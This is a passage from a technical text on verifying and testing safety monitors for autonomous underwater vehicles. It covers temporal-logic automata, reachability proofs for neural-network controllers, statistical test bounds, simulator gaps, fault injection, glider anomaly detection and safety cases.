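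| Response due | Clock passes 125 | Violation |
| Loitering | Pipe detected | Pipe visible |
| Loitering | Vehicle stops loitering | Response due, with the clock set to 120 |

The automaton needs five states and one clock, however long the mission lasts, so engineers can review every transition. They can also shorten the two time limits to a few seconds and compare the program with the formula on every short sequence of events.

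An automaton that only reports violations would raise the alarm after 125 seconds, when the vehicle has already broken the rule. To enforce the rule, the monitor could itself command loitering shortly before the deadline.

*Modeling and Safety Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Behaviors* (2024) proposes modelling the vehicle's behaviour as timed automata too, with separate observer automata for the rules. Engineers can then look for rule violations in the model before testing the real controller.

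### A correct automaton with wrong sensor data

The automaton's "lost" signal comes from the sonar network. If the network keeps classifying a ridge in the sand as the pipe, the automaton stays in the "pipe visible" state and never requires the vehicle to loiter.

Occasional errors also matter because each false detection resets the clock. Suppose the network checks for the pipe once a second and, when there is no pipe, wrongly detects it in 1% of checks. If these errors are independent, the clock takes almost four minutes on average to reach 120 seconds. At an error rate of 5%, it takes about 2.6 hours. The automaton implements its rule correctly in both cases. Requiring several detections in a row before resetting the clock would help with isolated errors, but not with the sand ridge.

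A better rule might require the vehicle to stay within 50 metres of the actual pipe, but the vehicle cannot directly observe that distance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that some properties cannot be monitored for this reason, while others depend on future behaviour or take too long to compute. They recommend that learned components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The pipe monitor could then treat "unknown" as "lost", which would also cover the case where the sonar stops sending data.

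### Calculating everywhere the vehicle could go

Reachability analysis can prove that a vehicle with a neural-network controller avoids certain states. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the basic method:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as all positions within a metre of a planned track.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands the network could give in those states.
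3. Use the equations of motion to calculate where those commands could take the vehicle.
4. Check whether the resulting set overlaps any unsafe states, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If N(x) is the network's command in state x and f describes the vehicle's motion, the exact sets are

R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = {f(x, N(x)) : x in Rₜ}.

Calculating exactly which states the vehicle can reach usually takes too much computation, so the software calculates larger sets that contain all of those states. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that this is enough for a proof, because if the larger sets contain no unsafe states, neither do the exact ones. If the larger sets do contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may not be able to reach them.

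Some of this excess arises inside the network. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs max(0, x), another outputs max(0, −x), and the network adds them. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The sum's true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together.

The excess grows faster when the analysis treats the controller separately from the vehicle. Suppose an AUV is up to 1 metre to either side of its track, and at each step its controller corrects half of the error. After one step it is at most 0.5 metres away. If the software records only that the position is between −1 and 1 metre and that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, it must allow for a vehicle 1 metre to the right that steers another 0.5 metres to the right. The computed set of positions then grows by half at every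 step and after ten steps extends almost 58 metres to either side, while the real vehicle is within a millimetre of its track.

*POLAR-Express* (2023) identifies this lost connection as the main reason simple combinations of network analysis and motion analysis perform poorly. Star sets preserve the connection by describing the vehicle's state and the controller's command with the same underlying variables, so the software keeps track of which command belongs to which state. *NNV* (2020) describes a tool based on star sets.

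Star sets can be exact for common types of network, but the software may have to split a set whenever a neuron could be either active or inactive. The number of pieces can grow quickly, and merging them to save time adds points that can't actually be reached. A fast analysis can therefore fail to prove safety. In the maze-navigation tests of *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), NNV and another tool, JuliaReach, finished every case within seconds, but some of their sets extended outside the safe region.

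### Verifying obstacle avoidance on an underwater vehicle

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, applied star sets to a simulated pipe-inspection vehicle that was 2 metres long and travelled at about 1.5 m/s. A learned controller had to steer it around a stationary box with 1-metre edges. The safety property was that the vehicle's position always stayed more than 2 metres from the centre of the box.

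The original simulation was too complicated to analyse, so they built a simpler model:

- A neural network with 70 hidden neurons replaced the forward-looking sonar. From the positions of the vehicle and the box, it calculated the distance to the box and how close the vehicle would come to it on its current course.
- The learned controller stayed the same, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.
- A third network, with 50 hidden neurons, replaced the nonlinear function that converts the controller's outputs into heading and speed commands.
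- A linear model with eight states replaced the vehicle's motion and its low-level controller. It covered horizontal movement only, at constant depth.

The analysis advanced one second at a time. It calculated the three networks' outputs exactly but merged the vehicle's possible states into one box-shaped set after each step.

| Scenario | Distance to obstacle at start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original path already misses the obstacle | 24 m | Safe, obstacle cleared after 24 s |
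| Vehicle heads for the middle of the obstacle | 49 m | Safe, obstacle cleared after 30 s |
| Vehicle starts close and heads for the obstacle | 17 m | Inconclusive, overlap after 11 s |
| A small early turn is enough | 31 m | Safe, obstacle cleared after 29 s |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the method scalable but do not report its running time. They describe the third scenario as unsafe, although they acknowledge that merging the sets made the result inconclusive. A single simulated run that entered the 2-metre zone would have settled the question. The published starting values for this scenario include an interval about 440 times as wide as the others, probably because a minus sign is missing. If the software used that interval, it may have caused some of the excess.

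The three successful proofs are valid for the simplified model but provide little evidence about a real vehicle. They cover only starting states within 0.0001 of chosen values, so each is close to a proof about a single run. In normal operation, the vehicle's position and speed would be far less certain.

The model's error is also large compared with the safety margin. If the vehicle's position is measured at its centre, a distance of 2 metres could leave a gap of only about 0.3 metres between its nose and a corner of the box. On a test path, the linear model was wrong by about 0.6 metres on average. The error matters less in the fourth scenario, where the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres from the obstacle. For the other scenarios, a convincing proof would have to add the largest plausible model error to the reachable sets.

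### Limits on size, perception and environment models

Tools have improved since 2020, but proofs about complete control loops still cover small networks and short periods. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a competition in which five tools analysed up to 12 benchmark systems. One of the tools, CORA, settled 21 of its 23 cases by proving the requirement or finding a violation, though it needed a smaller starting set in one of them. These are some of its results:

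| System | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 100 | 5 s | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadcopter reaching and holding a height | 192 | 5 s | 30 s | Proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 128 | 6 s | 423 s | Proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 6 s | 2 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 s | 100 s | Unknown |

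The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on sets of possible inputs instead of single points, which made it about 200 times faster to verify. Choosing a training method with verification in mind may therefore help as much as a better verification tool.

The docking result is more discouraging because the calculated set grew out of control, even though the spacecraft's motion is linear and simulated runs looked stable. The calculation began with a 36-metre-wide square of possible positions, far more realistic than the tiny starting sets in the underwater study.

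Forty seconds is also short for an AUV that may operate for hours. Engineers can avoid analysing the whole mission if they prove that the vehicle always returns to its set of starting states, because the same proof then applies again. But the networks, the model and the environment must satisfy the proof's assumptions throughout the mission.

A separate annual competition tests verification tools on neural networks in isolation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A proof about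 an isolated network can rule out bad outputs for a stated set of inputs, but it does not establish what the vehicle will do with the network's outputs.

Perception networks are also hard to verify because engineers can't write down the set of all sonar images that contain a pipe. They can prove that small changes to a recorded image, such as altering each pixel by up to 2%, barely change the estimated pipe position. Such a proof covers small disturbances but not a new type of seabed. Zheng and colleagues cite methods that extend this analysis to networks that label each part of an image. The underwater study avoided the problem by replacing the sonar with a function of position, so its proof assumes that the vehicle never misses an obstacle.

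A model of the environment also has to include every disturbance that matters. The underwater study assumes no currents, moving obstacles or damaged thrusters. A vehicle can monitor some of these assumptions during the mission, as in the confidence composition of Ruchkin and colleagues, but only if its engineers have identified them.

### Statistical guarantees for learned monitors

When the monitor is itself a neural network, engineers can still prove that the surrounding code reacts correctly to its output. They usually cannot prove that the output is right, because no formula defines when the sonar network is about to fail, so they have to estimate the monitor's error rate from tests.

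Suppose engineers finish training a monitor and then test it on n independent dangerous cases, and it detects all of them. With confidence 1 − δ, its miss rate is at most about

ln(1/δ) / n.

If the monitor misses none of 300 independent cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% at 95% confidence. The engineers need new cases if they change the monitor after seeing the results. Images from the same dive are not independent, so 300 images from three dives would be much weaker evidence.

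The limit is valid only for the mix of dangers in the test. Suppose 90% of the cases involve murky water, which the monitor always detects, and 10% involve fishing nets, which it misses 5% of the time. Its overall miss rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of passing the test without a miss. At a new site where half of the dangers are nets, its miss rate is 2.5%, and the limit from the test no longer applies.

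Statistical model checking applies the same idea to the whole vehicle. Software runs many simulations, checks each against a temporal-logic rule, and estimates how often the vehicle obeys it. Engineers can include the learned monitor, the switching logic and the fallback without analysing their internals. The result gives a probability and a confidence level, for example 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs obey the rule.

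Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used a related method that also measures the margin by which each run obeys the rule. They tested four learned controllers for an underwater vehicle following a pipe. The rule required the vehicle to return within a set time if it left the right range of distances for its sonar. They ran each controller 5,000 times in a simple, partly linear model and 300 times in a realistic physics simulator, with three minutes of data per run.

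The table shows cautious estimates, at 95% confidence, of the margin that 90% of runs achieved and the average margin in the worst 10%. The margins are distances, presumably in metres, and a negative number means the vehicle broke the rule. The first column identifies the safety range used to train each controller.

| Controller | 90% of runs, simple model | 90% of runs, realistic simulator | Worst 10%, simple model | Worst 10%, realistic simulator |
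|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | −5.1 | −2.3 | −13.1 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 | −8.8 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

Controller 15 passes the 90% test in the simple model but fails it in the realistic simulator. Even 5,000 runs could not reveal this, because the problem was the model, not the sample size. Controller 30 passes the test in both but does badly in its worst runs. Checking only how often a vehicle obeys a rule can therefore miss severe failures.

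The simple model was still useful for comparing controllers, because the two that did best in it also did best in the realistic simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues tried to predict a safe margin in the realistic simulator from the simple model's results and the measured differences between the two. For controller 10, the cautious 90% estimate put the difference at up to 15.3, and subtracting that from the simple model's margin of 10.1 gives −5.2. The predicted margins were negative for all four controllers, so this calculation could not certify any of them, including the two that passed every test.

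Conformal prediction makes a weaker claim. Its limit on false alarms, for example, does not cover missed detections or collisions.

| Method | What it establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | No run from the stated starting set reaches an unsafe state | The model includes all relevant behaviour |
| Statistical model checking | The vehicle obeys a rule in at least a stated share of runs, with stated confidence | Future runs come from the same distribution as the tests |
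| Conformal prediction | An error bound or false-alarm limit holds at a stated average rate | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable |

Engineers can combine these methods. Suppose they record the largest error in the estimated distance to the pipe on each of 99 calibration missions. On a new, comparable mission, the largest error has at most a 5% probability of exceeding the 95th smallest of these values. If that value is 2 metres, they can use reachability analysis to prove that the vehicle stays safe with any error up to 2 metres. The proof then covers at least 95% of such missions, on average over possible calibration sets. They need the largest error from each mission because a bound that holds for 95% of individual images will almost certainly fail somewhere in a mission with thousands of them.

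Zheng and colleagues cite work on conformal bounds that vary with the vehicle's state. Such bounds could be tighter close to the pipe than far from it, but they still depend on calibration data from similar conditions.

### Foundation models as assistants to verification

Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 paper is a research agenda for vehicles and other machines that use foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The researchers do not expect anyone to fully verify a general-purpose foundation model in the near future. They propose that the model suggest actions, specifications and tests, and that smaller components, which engineers can check, accept or reject them. During operation, a Simplex design would limit the model's authority over the vehicle.

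The agenda cites existing results for several parts of this plan, but it does not demonstrate the complete design:

| Task | Existing results | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying learned controllers | Proofs for an emergency-braking system | Connect proofs about components into a claim about the whole vehicle |
| Creating tests | TARGET turns traffic rules into simulated scenarios, and SAFE does the same with crash reports | Measure whether tests cover relevant objects, events and known failures |
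| Writing specifications | For ordinary software, models suggest specifications and verification tools check them | Draft monitors and safety limits for vehicles, then check them formally |
| Controlling a vehicle safely | RusTReach combines a learned navigation policy with reachability analysis during operation | Link the monitor to all the evidence from design and testing |

The proposals in the last column are plausible, but the first is probably the hardest. A proof about a planner assumes that the planner has an accurate picture of its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from that picture, whom the vehicle may hit even if every later step of reasoning is formally correct. They propose recording the source and estimated error of each piece of information, but combining these into a guarantee for the whole vehicle is an open problem.

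Drafting monitors is a more realistic near-term use for language models. A model could translate the pipe rule into temporal logic, and conventional software could prove that the resulting automaton matches the formula. But the same proof would succeed for the original formula, which makes the vehicle loiter after it has found the pipe again. Zheng and colleagues warn that a valid formula can leave out an important exception.

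Engineers could look for such mistakes by generating short examples on which two possible formulas disagree, such as a pipe that reappears after 122 seconds. An AUV operator could then tell them which behaviour is right. The engineers would still have to choose the 120-second and 5-second limits from tests, because a proof can confirm that the monitor applies those limits but not that they are safe.

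## Testing monitors with simulation, injected faults and sea trials

Engineers need tests to find out whether a monitor's limits suit the vehicle, since a proof can only confirm that the monitor applies those limits correctly. They should decide what to measure before testing starts, because a monitor can do well on one measure and be useless by another.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
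|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Faults with an alarm in time, divided by all faults | Counting alarms that come too late |
| False alarms per hour | Separate alarms without a fault, divided by fault-free hours | Reporting a share of frames instead |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the last moment when the response still works | Reporting only the average |
| Calibration | Share of cases rated at, say, 10% risk that end in harm | Having too few cases at low risks |
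| Harm avoided | Accidents without the monitor minus accidents with it, in matched runs | Treating every correct alarm as a prevented accident |
| Missions lost | Missions the monitor ended although the vehicle could have finished safely | Testing only missions with serious faults |
| Computing cost | Longest processing time, memory and energy on the vehicle's own computer | Measuring on a desktop computer |

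Sharifi (2024) stresses in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that a monitor has to predict a violation early enough for corrective action to work. The warning time needed depends on the vehicle. Ten seconds' warning of an obstacle is enough for a car that can stop in four seconds, but not for an AUV that needs 17.

### Why accuracy on individual frames misleads

Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second during a ten-hour dive, and a fault affects the last six minutes. The fault covers 1% of the 360,000 frames, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

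The share of faulty frames detected is a better measure, but it ignores timing. One monitor may miss every tenth faulty frame and raise the alarm almost immediately. Another may miss the first 36 seconds and detect everything after that. Both detect 90% of the faulty frames, but at 1.5 m/s a vehicle using the second monitor travels 54 metres before the alarm.

False alarms have the same problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy frames, those roughly 356 frames could form one continuous 36-second alarm or 356 separate interruptions. Engineers therefore need to count whole events and set rules in advance for when two alarms count as one and how late an alarm may come.

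### How much a test result proves

A monitor that detects all the faults in 300 independent trials has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on its miss rate, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and engineers would need 473 trials in total, with no other misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The bounds for individual types of fault are much weaker. Stojcsics and colleagues ran three missions for each type of thruster damage, so even three detections would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% for that type.

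Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in one hour per 1,000, and the monitor detects it 98% of the time. In a healthy hour, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over 100,000 hours, this gives:

- 100 hours with a fault, of which the monitor detects 98.
- 99,900 healthy hours, of which 999 have a false alarm.

Only 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Detecting every fault would barely change this share. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 1,000 hours. If a second check with the same error rates and independent errors had to confirm each alarm, about 91% of alarms would be real, but the pair would miss 4% of faults instead of 2%.

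In a test with equal numbers of faulty and healthy hours, the same monitor would give 98 real alarms for every false one, which would hide the problem. Engineers should therefore measure the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then use the fault rate they expect at sea to calculate what share of alarms would be real.

### From recorded logs to open water

Engineers usually start with cheap tests that cannot damage the vehicle and move towards realistic ones.

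| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | False alarms on real sensor data | How the vehicle would have moved after an alarm |
| Software simulation | Effects of the monitor's actions in thousands of rare situations | Anything the simulator does not model |
| Hardware in the loop | Missed deadlines, overloaded computers, fins that turn the wrong way | Real sensors and real water |
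| Tank or closed course | Real motion and physical damage | Long distances, strong currents, marine life |
| Open water | Combinations of conditions that nobody planned | Most rare faults, because time at sea is short |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's own computer runs its normal software but receives simulated sensor data. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (Meyers and Mangelson, 2025) describes such tests on CougUV, a small torpedo-shaped AUV. HoloOcean, an underwater simulator, supplied the sensor data, and the vehicle's real fins moved in response. Meyers and Mangelson tuned the depth controller in more than 50 simulated runs before testing the vehicle in a pool and a reservoir.

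The settings for holding a depth or a height above the bottom worked well on the real vehicle. Heading control at the surface matched the simulation less well, mainly because small waves sometimes uncovered the top fin, and the simulator did not model this. Meyers and Mangelson tested controllers rather than monitors, but a monitor that compares predicted and measured turns would probably raise false alarms whenever this vehicle surfaced.

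The simulated mission used 26.5% of the processor's capacity, compared with 27.4% for the same mission in the reservoir. Processor and memory use were lower in simulation for all five missions compared, probably because the computer did not have to run the real sensors' software. A hardware-in-the-loop test can therefore show that a monitor needs far too much processing power or memory, but if the monitor only just fits, engineers should leave some spare capacity for higher use on the real vehicle.

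### What underwater simulators model poorly

UUV Simulator, Stonefish and HoloOcean have different weaknesses. UUV Simulator adds underwater physics to Gazebo, a general robot simulator. *Stonefish* (2025) calls its hydrodynamics simple and Gazebo's images poor. *OceanSim* (2025) also finds a large gap between Gazebo's camera images and real ones, though both papers promote rival simulators.

HoloOcean produces more realistic images and several kinds of sonar data. It originally relied on a game engine's physics. Version 2.0 added standard equations of motion for torpedo-shaped AUVs, but users must supply their own for other vehicles. The new version also has a new sonar model based on ray casting, according to *A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (2025).

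Stonefish simulates motion better because it calculates the water's forces from the vehicle's shape. Attia, Costa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Realistic 3D Sonar Simulation* that its sonar is still mainly a rendering method. Real sound bends as its speed changes through the water, bounces between surfaces, and interferes with itself. Robot simulators leave out most of this or approximate it. HoloOcean, for example, approximates echoes that arrive by several paths.

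Attia and colleagues built a simulated 3D sonar that detects only the first surface in each direction, then compared its output with a real scan of a steel harbour wall. The real scan had fewer and less evenly spread points, lacked parts of the wall, and contained clutter that the simulation did not reproduce. They compared only one type of scene, and only by eye, so they did not measure the size of the gap between simulated and real scans. The differences still show why simulated sonar is a poor basis for setting a monitor's alarm threshold, because an out-of-distribution monitor calibrated on such clean data might flag almost every real scan.

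The gap may be worse for side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed on either side of a vehicle. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* reports that simulators still have trouble reproducing the details of side-scan images and suggests adding noise to make simulated images more realistic.

The kind of noise matters. Aldhaheri, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development*, describe adding Gaussian noise as a common approach, and recommend a Gauss–Markov process for disturbances that persist over time. In its standard form, the error n changes according to

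dn/dt = −n/τ + w,

where w is random noise and τ determines how long an error lasts. (The published equation omits n from the term −n/τ, which would make the error drift away without limit.) A monitor that averages 20 readings can remove much of the noise if each reading's error is independent. It cannot remove a current or sensor drift that lasts several minutes, so a test with only independent noise makes the monitor look too good.

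### Checking whether results transfer

One way to test a simulator is to give it the commands from a real run and compare the simulated motion with the real motion. Zhang, Song and colleagues (*FinsSim*, 2026) did this for an eight-thruster robot in a pool, using three models of the water's forces. They then trained a controller in each model and tested each controller on the real robot. The robot had to hold eight set positions, staying within 10 centimetres on each axis and 10 degrees of heading for 10 seconds.

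| Model used in simulation | Normalised error in replayed motion | Positions held by real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equations, calibrated in the pool | 0.32 | 7 of 8 |
| Forces calculated from the robot's shape | 1.10 | 0 of 8 |
| Simplified equations | 1.37 | 0 of 8 |

The replay test was therefore a good predictor of which controllers would fail. Randomly varying the simulator during training, another common remedy, reduced the position error of the shape-based controller from 0.75 to 0.20 metres, but the robot still held none of the eight positions.

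The evidence comes from one robot in one pool. The replayed motions also resembled those used to calibrate the best model, which may partly explain its low error. Zhang and colleagues tested controllers, but engineers can check a monitor in a similar way by creating the same fault in the tank and in the simulator, then comparing how often and how quickly the alarm sounds. If the alarm takes 2 seconds in simulation and 10 in the tank, they should not rely on simulated warning times.

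### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing failures to test how a system responds. Engineers can damage the hardware, for example by removing a propeller blade. They can also freeze or delay a sensor's readings, stop a program, or weaken a simulated thruster.

Each trial needs a fault, a severity, a starting time and a duration. Varying the starting time matters because a weak thruster may show in a turn but not when the vehicle drifts. Engineers should also make some faults develop gradually. Marine growth weakens a thruster over weeks, and a monitor that detects a sudden loss of power may miss the gradual decline.

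To measure the monitor's benefit, engineers can run the same missions with and without the fault, and with and without the monitor. These illustrative figures are for 200 simulated missions of each kind:

| Missions | Vehicles lost without monitor | Vehicles lost with monitor | Missions ended needlessly with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Without a fault | 0 | 0 | 12 |

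If one real mission in 50 has such a fault, the monitor saves about 4.5 vehicles per 1,000 missions and needlessly ends about 59 missions. The monitor is worth using if losing a vehicle is worse than losing about 13 missions. Stojcsics et al. made similar comparisons with and without their safety software, as did Tsai and Hariri. The trials should also include mild faults, because the SPAR tests showed that a model can look perfect on severe faults by aborting every time.

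Injecting a fault into real hardware can reveal effects that are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the position and heading that their robot's controller received, and measured the result using the clean estimate. The added errors had standard deviations of 10 degrees in heading and only 5 centimetres on each position axis. The robot's actual position error grew to 66 centimetres, and it held two of the eight positions, down from seven without the added errors. A monitor that classed 5-centimetre errors as harmless could have missed the problem.

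Siil (2021), in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, introduced DESCRETE, a testbed for simulating faults and cyberattacks on an AUV, and proposed a method for finding which failures matter most. Engineers list the mission's objectives, trace each one to the systems it needs, and work out what happens when those systems fail. They then fix the worst problems and repeat the analysis. This is a good source of faults to inject because it starts from what the mission needs and can reveal important systems that a list of familiar breakdowns would leave out.

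### Searching for the edge of safe behaviour

Most random tests cover situations that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but a monitor is more likely to make mistakes near the boundary between them. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) developed MLCSHE, a method for finding cases near this boundary, in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. They used a simulated car that had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

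The method searches for combinations of a driving scenario and an obstacle detector's output. A scenario includes the weather, the time of day and the shape of the road. The search software generates the detector's output itself, and can place a false pedestrian in the image or move a detected vehicle. Each combination has 29 adjustable values, too many to test exhaustively.

The search works like this:

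1. Create one group of scenarios and a separate group of detector outputs.
2. Combine members of the two groups, run each combination in the simulator, and record whether the car gets too close.
3. Estimate the share of similar combinations that are unsafe. The target is 10%, which defines the boundary.
4. Give the best scores to combinations closest to this target.
5. Keep some of the best scenarios and outputs, mix and alter others to make new ones, and repeat.

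The boundary is a probability because the simulator moves pedestrians randomly, and because small changes can make a neural network behave very differently. The table shows how many distinct boundary cases each method found in 1,300 simulations, averaged over ten repetitions. A smaller tolerance required a case to be closer to the target.

| Tolerance | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
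|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

At a tolerance of 0.10, MLCSHE found two and a half times as many cases as the ordinary genetic algorithm, and random search found almost none. That tolerance is loose, since it is as large as the 10% target. At 0.03, the genetic algorithm did better than MLCSHE. MLCSHE therefore seems more useful for mapping a wide area around the boundary than for locating it precisely.

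The experiments used one driving system in city traffic and took more than 1,800 hours of computing. Sharifi and colleagues had not yet used the results to build a monitor. For an AUV, the scenarios could include currents and buried sections of pipe, and the altered outputs could place the pipe in the wrong position.

Boundary cases help engineers find a monitor's weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will fail at sea. The search targets difficult cases, so the miss rate among them is usually much higher than on ordinary missions. Engineers need a separate random sample for the 300-trial calculation.

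### Evidence from gliders at sea

Real faults are rare, but some groups have tested detectors on recordings of them. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* covers four missions off Florida and Georgia, totalling about 2,700 kilometres and 128 days. The detector estimates a glider's speed through the water from its path and heading, and raises an alarm if the speed leaves a normal range. The researchers compared the alarms with pilots' notes and detailed sensor data. Several problems probably involved sharks or remoras, fish that attach themselves to larger animals.

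| Glider | Distance | Problem in pilots' account | Alarm (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | 600 km | Remoras or an obstruction, 12–13 October 2022 | 13 October, about 15:00 |
| USF-Sam | 610 km | Remoras, 11–12 March 2023 | 11 March, about 20:00 |
| USF-Gansett | 1,100 km | Shark strike, 12 November 2021, 22:32 | 12 November, about 22:00 |
| USF-Stella | 400 km | Several impacts and a broken wing support | 2 April 2023, about 15:00 |

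The detector found a problem in all four missions, which is encouraging because nobody had simulated or injected the faults. With so few missions, this result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The USF-Gansett detection is less convincing than the others because the alarm came about half an hour before the apparent shark strike, although the times may be approximate.

The researchers give no count of false alarms. All four missions included a known problem, and some of the detector's settings differed between missions. If the researchers adjusted those settings after looking at the recordings, the results are too optimistic. A stronger test would keep the settings fixed and also run the detector on many uneventful missions.

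The detector's step for dismissing false alarms could not have worked with the published settings. The step compares two estimates of the ocean current and dismisses an alarm if their scaled difference exceeds 1.0. The formula divides the difference by twice the highest current speed in either estimate so far. Two currents can differ by at most the sum of their speeds, which is no more than twice that highest speed, so the result can never exceed 1.0.

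For USF-Sam, the researchers also simulated detection during the mission, using only the data files the glider had transmitted. These can contain fewer than 30 variables, compared with about 3,000 in the full recording. The alarm came at about 03:00 on 12 March, seven hours later than with the full data. Gliders usually surface every four hours, so pilots on shore could not have reacted immediately in either case. Yang, Hou and colleagues had earlier tested the detector on two deployments, by the gliders Stella and Angus (*Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Verified by Deployment Data*, 2022).

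The topic model of Raanan and colleagues raised no false alarm on a recording of an uneventful AUV mission, which provides some of the missing evidence. But the observations in that recording were not independent, and a single mission is little evidence of what fraction of future missions would have a false alarm.

### Scarce failures and familiar test data

Waiting for enough real failures is impractical. If a one-hour fault occurs on average once every 1,000 hours, collecting 300 of them would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation. The best approach is to use injected faults to estimate the detection rate and long recordings of healthy missions to estimate the false-alarm rate. Engineers can then use the few real failures to check whether the injected ones are realistic.

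Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the monitor's design, as in the thruster tests of Stojcsics and colleagues, where the training and test sets shared samples from the same missions. Engineers should assign each mission entirely to one set. To test whether a monitor works in a new harbour, they should keep all the data from one harbour out of training. They should also choose the alarm threshold without using the test data, because that choice is part of training.

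A monitor tested only on faults its designers listed may miss ones they didn't think of. A list of thruster failures, for example, would probably not include a remora attaching itself to the vehicle. Engineers can leave one type of fault out of training, check whether the monitor still responds to it, and repeat this for every type. They can also ask a separate team to choose faults without telling the monitor's designers. Neither method covers every possible failure, but both are harder tests than one that uses only familiar faults.

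### Retesting after updates

A software update can invalidate earlier test results even if it does not change the monitor. A retrained sonar network may fail on different images, and a new thruster controller may produce motion that the monitor classes as abnormal. Fixes also need testing. Most of Waymo's school-bus violations reportedly happened after an update meant to prevent them.

After each update, engineers can replay all their recorded missions and repeat the injected faults, which will reveal old problems that have returned. But the designers will gradually adapt the monitor to these tests, so they also need some new trials each time. Three hundred successes with the previous version do not establish a 1% miss rate for the new one.

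Some test evidence still applies after an update. MLCSHE's boundary describes which detector outputs are dangerous, whatever detector produces them, so it should remain useful after engineers retrain the detector. They would have to repeat the search if they changed how the car plans or brakes. Before giving a new monitor control, engineers can run it alongside the old one on real missions and record when the two disagree. This lets them collect false-alarm data at sea without the new monitor being able to end a mission.

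## Building the safety case and meeting standards

Proofs, tests and mission recordings each support part of the claim that a vehicle is safe, and engineers have to explain how together they support the whole claim. They do this in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that inspects pipes in a sheltered bay therefore doesn't cover the same AUV in the open sea.

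### A safety case for an AUV monitor

Suppose an operator wants to claim that it will lose at most one AUV to thruster faults in 1,000 pipe inspections. That claim depends on the three claims in this table, where the evidence is illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects dangerous faults in time | It detected all 300 injected faults early enough for the response to work | Engineers chose the faults, and a slowly tightening fishing net may look different |
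| The response is safe | A proof that the fallback stays in the recoverable set, and 300 trials of the real software without a loss | The proof covers a model of the vehicle, and the trials may share its mistakes |
| The assumptions hold | In 100 recorded missions, currents, sensor errors and delays stayed within the proof's limits | Those missions may have been easier than the ones in which thrusters fail |

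The proof covers every state in the model. The trials are used to check that the real software behaves like the model, and the recordings are used to check that real sea conditions match it.

With no failures in any of the three records, the upper limits at 95% confidence are about 1% for late or missed detections, 1% for failed responses and 3% for missions with a broken assumption. All three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence. When a fault occurs, the chance of at least one of these failures is at most the sum of the limits, 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. If one mission in 50 has a dangerous fault, the operator loses at most one vehicle in 1,000 missions.

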